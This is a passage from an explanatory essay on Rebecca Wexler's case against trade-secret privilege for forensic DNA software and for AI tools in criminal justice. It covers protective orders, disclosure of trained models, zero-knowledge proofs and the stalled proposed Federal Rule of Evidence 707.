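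Wexler's work also treats reading code as insufficient. In *Adversarial Scrutiny of Evidentiary Statistical Software* (2022), Rediet Abebe, Wexler and colleagues proposed that defence teams test a program on the conditions most relevant to their client's case. A program with an excellent average record can still do badly on, for example, a faint mixture of DNA from four relatives.

### Do protective orders keep secrets?

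The most useful evidence comes from prosecutions for stealing trade secrets, where the defendant may be a competitor. In *Your Secrets Are Safe With Us* (2015), Justice Department lawyers Levine and Flowers wrote that there had been hundreds of federal investigations and prosecutions since 1996, and that apparently none had led to a secret's public disclosure.

That record supports Wexler, with some qualifications. Levine and Flowers wanted to persuade companies to report thefts, and a quiet leak to a rival would not count as public disclosure. Theft prosecutions also fall under their own statute, which requires judges to protect the secret and lets the government appeal immediately if a judge orders disclosure. In other federal criminal cases, the judge decides whether to issue a protective order. Prosecutors sometimes try to keep the secret from the defence altogether. In a case about the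 cancer drug Taxol, the defendants asked that selected members of their team be given access, and the government proposed that the judge approve redacted documents instead.

The number of cases gives forensic software vendors a further reason to worry. Perlin says Cybergenetics has worked on more than a thousand. If experts read the code in a thousand cases, and each reading carried a 1 in 10,000 chance of a leak (an invented figure), the chance of at least one leak would be nearly 10%. A court can also lift its own order. The New Jersey Appellate Division wrote that a federal judge had unsealed FST's code, though FST belonged to a public agency, not a company with a product to sell.

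By the time of *Pickett*, the two sides were arguing more about the terms of access than about access itself. Cybergenetics would let an expert view the code on a computer it supplied, under video surveillance, with only pen and paper for notes. Any breach would bring an automatic $1 million penalty. Adams objected that these terms ruled out running the code or emailing specialists in other fields, and doubted that any expert would accept the liability. Such terms largely make Perlin's point true, because someone who can only look at 170,000 lines of code will learn little from them. Perlin estimated that reading them all at ten lines an hour would take eight and a half years. But those lines include the user interface and the database connections, and a reviewer who can search and run the code need not read every line.

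Pickett's proposed order also provided for a stand-alone computer and excluded anyone with a commercial interest in competing software. It would have let the expert use software tools and copy relevant extracts into a report. The court said a protective order must have "teeth". According to Criminal Legal News, the penalties the court suggested included suspension of a lawyer's licence and criminal contempt. New Jersey's attorney general conceded at oral argument that disclosure would not prejudice the state.

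### Would developers stop investing?

Perlin told the California courts that copying by rivals would cause the company irreparable harm. The legal scholar Natalie Ram argues, according to a summary in Written Description, that secrecy is not necessary for an efficient level of innovation in criminal justice technology. Siems, Strandburg and Vincent argue more narrowly in the *Hastings Law Journal* that shielding trade secrets from court-ordered disclosure is unlikely to advance even the goals of trade-secret law.

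Only the limited claim bears on Wexler's proposal. Perlin is probably right that publishing the code would help rivals, and Ram would have to answer that point. But a protective order that excludes competitors keeps the secret from everyone who might profit from it. The developer loses only the expense of arranging the reviews and the expected cost of a leak.

STRmix suggests that a software developer can succeed without claiming trade secrecy in court. According to Forensic Magazine, its developer has never made such a claim, and an Illinois court has ordered the developer to open the code to review. By 2021 more than 45 laboratories were using STRmix, including the FBI's, as Brann noted from an earlier appeal. The success of one competitor is evidence against the prediction that no company would invest on these terms, though it does not prove that every company would.

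Perlin's evidence on open-source DNA programs has also shifted. In 2014 Perlin dismissed them as short and typically not validated before release. In *Anderson*, Cybergenetics used publicly available programs to support TrueAllele's result, and Bove described their source code as "readily accessible". One of them, EuroForMix, gave a match statistic of 17.2 trillion for the gun, higher than TrueAllele's.

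## From forensic software to AI systems

TrueAllele, like most DNA software, applies a statistical model that people designed. Many newer police tools learn their rules from examples instead, and Wexler wants the law to treat both kinds alike. In January 2024 she testified at a Senate Judiciary Committee hearing on AI in criminal investigations and prosecutions. She asked for vendors to open their tools to independent researchers, and for a statute to stop either side in a criminal case from using a trade-secret privilege to withhold relevant evidence.

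To get the audits, she suggested that Congress let police agencies spend federal grants on an AI system only if its vendor allows outside researchers to evaluate it. She called this more modest than making every tool open source or having judges exclude the results. A vendor could still refuse, as Cybergenetics refused her group a research licence, but it would lose federally funded customers. The statute she asked for would cover only federal criminal cases. The grant condition would also reach state and local police, but not a city that bought the software with its own money.

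Her examples show why she wanted audits as well as disclosure. By her count, police had allegedly wrongly arrested or jailed at least six people after mistaken face-recognition matches. In Chicago, police found no corroborating evidence of gunfire in 90% of the deployments prompted by a gunshot-detection system, though some of those alarms may have been real shots that left no trace. An audit before police bought the tool might prevent a wrongful arrest. Even without the privilege, disclosure would come too late to do so, because a defendant can't subpoena anything until there is a case.

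Wexler's testimony contains less evidence that trade-secret claims have kept defendants from examining these newer tools. Her examples of blocked access were the Robinson, Chubbs and Ocasio cases and New York's FST software, and none involved face matching or gunshot detection.

In *AI in Criminal Justice*, a handbook chapter published in April 2026, Wexler says that debates about automated justice have overlooked who owns the tools. The chapter covers AI at every stage from policing to parole, but it repeats her 2018 case against the privilege. Reusing that case is reasonable because her account of the privilege's history and of trade-secret law doesn't depend on how a program works, although how it works does affect whether disclosure would help the defence.

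A month later, in *Metrics Not Thresholds* (2026), Wexler turned to how regulators should treat AI tools in criminal justice. She argues that they should require or encourage measures of reliability that the people using the results can understand, rather than set minimum performance standards.

Suppose a face-matching program wrongly matches two different people once in 100,000 comparisons. A false match is very unlikely if police compare a photograph with one suspect, but they should expect about 100 false matches if they search a database of 10 million people. To understand this difference, a detective would need to know the error rate and the size of the database, not just that a regulator had certified the program as accurate enough.

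But a threshold keeps a bad tool away from people who would misread its error rate, and a measure is only as reliable as the tests used to produce it. TrueAllele's likelihood ratio of 11.5 trillion in *Anderson* was almost impossible to check, even though it was easy to communicate.

### What the defence would need from a trained model

Programmers build a trained model by writing code that adjusts a set of numbers, called weights, until the model's outputs fit a collection of examples, called training data. The finished code may say little about how the model treats a particular person. Take a made-up risk score:

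score = a × (number of prior arrests) + b × (1 if under 25, otherwise 0)

A 22-year-old with three prior arrests scores 4 if both weights are 1. If b is 6 instead, the same code gives that person a score of 9, two-thirds of which comes from being young.

Wexler's 2018 article describes a New York prisoner who ran into this problem, and Michaels (2023) retells the case in *Elevating Corporate Profits over Individual Liberty*. The board denied parole because of a flawed risk score. The prisoner found a mistake in the score's input data but could not prove that it mattered, because the developer treated the weights as trade secrets and the code would not have helped without them.

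Even the weights of a large neural network are hard to use, because there may be millions or billions of them and an expert can't read through them to find out why the program matched a suspect's face. This strengthens Mark Perlin's argument that testing a program is better than reading it. It also means that the defence needs a working copy, or at least supervised use of one, so that an expert can check whether the program still finds a match when the lighting changes, or whether it also picks out people who merely look like the suspect.

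Some of the most useful information for a defence expert is outside the model and cannot be found by studying its weights. For example, the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to the federal rules of evidence, reviewed *Gatlin v. Welle*, a lawsuit by a man whom St Louis police had arrested and jailed largely because of a mistaken face match. The officers had no training in the software, and the database they searched consisted largely of people of colour with traffic tickets.

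The committee's materials also describe a New York trust dispute, *Matter of Weber*, in which an expert had checked a damages calculation with Microsoft's Copilot and could not remember what they had typed. The judge tried the program and got a different figure each time from the same question. The other side can test a result from such a system only if the vendor or the user has kept the exact input, the version and the settings and the other side can get them.

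Wexler's proposed statute can accommodate all this because it covers "relevant evidence", not only source code. But it cannot make vendors produce what they never had. A company that builds its product on another firm's model may not hold the training data, and the defence would then need a second subpoena.

Trained models also change what a protective order has to prevent. Michaels argues that an expert who examines an AI tool is unlikely to be able to build a competing one, because such tools are hard to recreate. That is plausible if the expert only inspects the tool, but a model's weights are stored in a file, and anyone who copies it has most of the product. A judge could prevent copying by keeping the model on a computer the vendor controls and letting the defence run its own inputs there.

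Patent courts already do something similar with source code. According to Michaels, a common order lets the other side inspect the code on a stand-alone computer while the code's owner watches. One judge called producing code "disruptive, expensive, and fraught with monumental opportunities to screw up", but still thought a defendant must produce it on request, within the usual limits on burden. This supports Wexler's comparison with civil litigation, because the trade-secret privilege seldom keeps relevant code from the other side in patent cases, even when the two sides are competitors.

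Garrett and Rudin (2024), a law professor and a computer scientist at Duke, would rather change which models the government uses. In *The Right to a Glass Box*, they argue that courts should presume in favour of AI whose reasoning people can follow, and make the government justify anything else. Judges have often tolerated opaque systems on the assumption that they are more accurate. Garrett and Rudin reply that interpretable models can be more accurate, and that opaque ones do predictably worse in criminal justice because the underlying records are full of errors. A judge who can't follow the model won't notice when it has used an incorrect record.

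This is most convincing for risk scores, which usually use a small number of recorded facts. Given a simple formula and its weights, the New York prisoner could have shown the effect of the error by hand. It is less obvious for face matching, where the input is a grid of pixels that individually mean little.

Wexler's proposal would still be needed if models were interpretable, because a vendor can keep even a two-line formula secret. A defendant may need an interpretable model as well as disclosure, since a huge network can remain hard to understand after the vendor has handed over everything.

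### Secrecy that belongs to the police

If a judge rejects the vendor's trade-secret claim, prosecutors may still be able to invoke the law-enforcement privilege, which protects investigative methods that would stop working if people knew about them. In *Law Enforcement Privilege* (2025), Wexler found that more than 1,100 federal opinions had cited it in forty years. Courts balance the interests on each side before they uphold it, but they have used it to stop defence experts from testing software whose output was direct evidence of guilt. In *United States v. Clements*, a judge in Ohio refused the defence a working copy of a surveillance program even though its output was the only evidence for several of the charges.

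The law-enforcement privilege can also serve a vendor's interests. Police departments that bought Stingrays, devices that trick nearby phones into giving up information, signed contracts promising to withhold details even "in response to court ordered disclosure". Wexler thinks no court should enforce such a promise, but the privilege gave the police a legal basis for keeping it. If a statute ended only the trade-secret privilege, police could still use the law-enforcement privilege to withhold these details.

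Wexler would keep the law-enforcement privilege, because she accepts that some people would evade detection if every police method were public. She proposes that judges ask how carefully the police guarded the information before the dispute. If a protective order can match those safeguards, the judge should normally order disclosure. For example, if hundreds of officers run a program on ordinary laptops, a single copy on a locked computer in an expert's office would add little risk.

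The test is sensible, but her argument about competitors does not apply to evasion. A defendant is unlikely to start a rival software company, but the defendant or their associates might well want to know how to avoid a surveillance tool. The protective order would therefore have to keep the details from the defendant as well as from the public. How much that matters depends on the tool. Reading TrueAllele's code would not help anyone change their DNA, but someone who knows a face-matching program's weak points might be able to exploit them.

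### Proof without disclosure

Wexler has also worked on a way to verify facts about a secret without revealing it. In 2022 she and four co-authors, including the cryptographers Ran Canetti and Shafi Goldwasser, published *Verification Dilemmas in Law and the Promise of Zero-Knowledge Proofs*. A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

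A standard illustration uses two balls, one red and one green, and a colour-blind sceptic who thinks they are identical. The sceptic holds one in each hand, puts them behind their back, and either swaps them or doesn't. The other person looks and says whether the balls have changed places. Someone who could not tell them apart would guess right half the time, so the chance of passing twenty rounds by luck is

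(1 ÷ 2)²⁰ ≈ 1 in a million

The sceptic ends up convinced that the balls differ, and still does not know which one is red.

In the same way, a software company could publish a kind of digital seal that fixes one exact version of its program. The company could later prove that the sealed version produced both the result in a defendant's case and the results in its validation studies. That would settle the dispute in *Pickett* over whether anyone had validated the version of TrueAllele that the state used, without any expert having to see the code.

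A proof about a program covers only what somebody decided in advance to prove. The expert who reviewed FST found a function that nobody outside the medical examiner's office had known to ask about. A proof that FST had run exactly as written would have been valid but would not have revealed that function. Proving that a program ran correctly also takes far more computing than running it, which is a serious obstacle for large neural networks. A judge could reasonably accept a proof on a narrow point, such as the version number, but it would be a poor reason to refuse a code review.

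### Proposed Rule 707

Federal rule-makers have approached the problem through admissibility. Rule 702 requires expert testimony to be reliable, but it does not clearly apply when a party presents a program's output without an expert. In a recent mail-theft case, *United States v. Gafford*, a federal appeals court accepted location data from an Apple AirTag based on testimony from its owner, who had tested it by mailing it to her brother but did not need to know how it worked. The rule-makers worry that courts could accept other output in the same way, such as a face match presented by an officer who only ran the software.

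*Proposed Rule of Evidence 707* (2026) quotes the main sentence of the proposed rule as published for comment in 2025. It applied to "machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert, if Rule 702 would have governed the same evidence from a witness. A court could admit the evidence only if it met Rule 702's requirements, which meant that it had to help the jury, rest on sufficient facts or data, come from reliable methods, and reflect a reliable application of those methods to the case. The published version also made an exception for simple scientific instruments.

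The main sentence did not mention source code or trade secrets. According to Bexis (2025), who writes for a blog on drug and device law, the committee planned to coordinate with its civil counterpart, which might take up disclosure of "source codes and trade secrets". A change to civil disclosure would do little for criminal defendants, because separate rules govern their discovery.

The committee received 59 written comments. Judge Jesse Furman, its chair, told the May 2026 meeting that three supported the rule without reservation, 27 supported it with changes, and 27 opposed it, according to the minutes attached to Furman (2026), *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association said that parties were already presenting AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases. The National Association of Criminal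 Defense Lawyers (NACDL, 2026) told the committee that its members, who include public defenders, had substantial experience with such evidence.

The Justice Department disagreed. Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that the department thought Rule 702 already covered AI evidence and the new rule addressed a speculative need. LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) reports that the American Bar Association also called the rule redundant. *Gafford* is evidence against their view, at least for simple devices, because the court there applied a weaker standard than Rule 702's.

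The committee's revised draft replaces "machine-generated" with "artificial intelligence", requires notice to the other side, and ordinarily requires an expert to explain to the judge how the system reliably produced the result. The text still doesn't mention trade secrets, but the explanatory note moves closer to Wexler's position. Under the note, a judge should consider whether the training data represent the population in the case, whether outsiders can get "meaningfully available research licenses", and whether the opponent has received the kind of information a human expert would disclose. If nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the judge should usually find it unreliable unless, for example, validation studies show a low error rate. The note's preference for explainable models is much weaker than Garrett and Rudin's.

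Under the revised draft of Rule 707, a vendor could keep its secret, but the prosecution might then lose the evidence. The trial judge in Chubbs's case had given prosecutors the same choice. But the rule would not have applied to Chubbs even in federal court, because Perlin was available to testify. Prosecutors in the TrueAllele cases generally have an expert, so Rule 702 or its state equivalent already applies. Rule 707 would matter more for face matching and other tools whose operators can't explain them.

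Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 may never take effect. On 7 May 2026 the committee decided to hold back the revised draft and consult technologists and lawyers in the autumn. A week later, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) put the earliest possible start more than three years away. The committee scheduled a symposium for October on whether the rule was necessary at all. In its *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, Lawyers for Civil Justice, a business-backed group, proposed that the symposium also discuss whether anyone can properly test machine-generated evidence at trial without an expert to cross-examine. No decision from the autumn meeting appears to be public. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

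### Beyond criminal trials

Some proposals would require AI companies to report on their systems to the government or submit them to outside audits, whether or not those systems are used in court. Wexler's proposals concern tools used in criminal justice, and her argument against the privilege does not commit her to a view on these wider rules.

In May 2025 John Villasenor, a professor of engineering and law at the University of California, Los Angeles, told a House hearing that broad reporting rules for AI would expose trade secrets to espionage. His testimony concerned regulation, not what a defendant may see under a court order, so a legislator could accept his argument and still vote to abolish the privilege in criminal cases.

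His objection does show where Wexler's reasoning weakens. A protective order lets a few named people see one company's secret. As Wexler told the Senate, a lawyer who leaked it could face a lawsuit from the owner, professional discipline and criminal contempt. Those penalties don't deter a foreign intelligence service. A reporting system could also gather many companies' secrets in one place, making it a more attractive target than an expert's stand-alone computer. The danger depends on what companies must report, since a table of error rates is much less useful to a spy than a file of model weights.

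The case for disclosure changes too. In a criminal trial, the state uses the tool against a particular person, who may go to prison and has a right to answer the evidence. Supporters of a general reporting rule couldn't rely on a defendant's right to a fair trial. The rule might prevent greater harm, but they would have to show that the public benefit justifies the risk to the companies. Decisions about parole and immigration detention fall in between because they put a person's liberty at stake outside a criminal trial, so ending the privilege in criminal cases might do nothing for the people affected.

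Wexler's own request for audits is another intermediate case. People can lose their liberty because of these tools, and the requirement that researchers have no stake in the outcome should exclude competitors. But no judge would supervise the research. The vendor would have to rely on its contract with the researchers unless Congress or the funding agency wrote the safeguards into the grant conditions.
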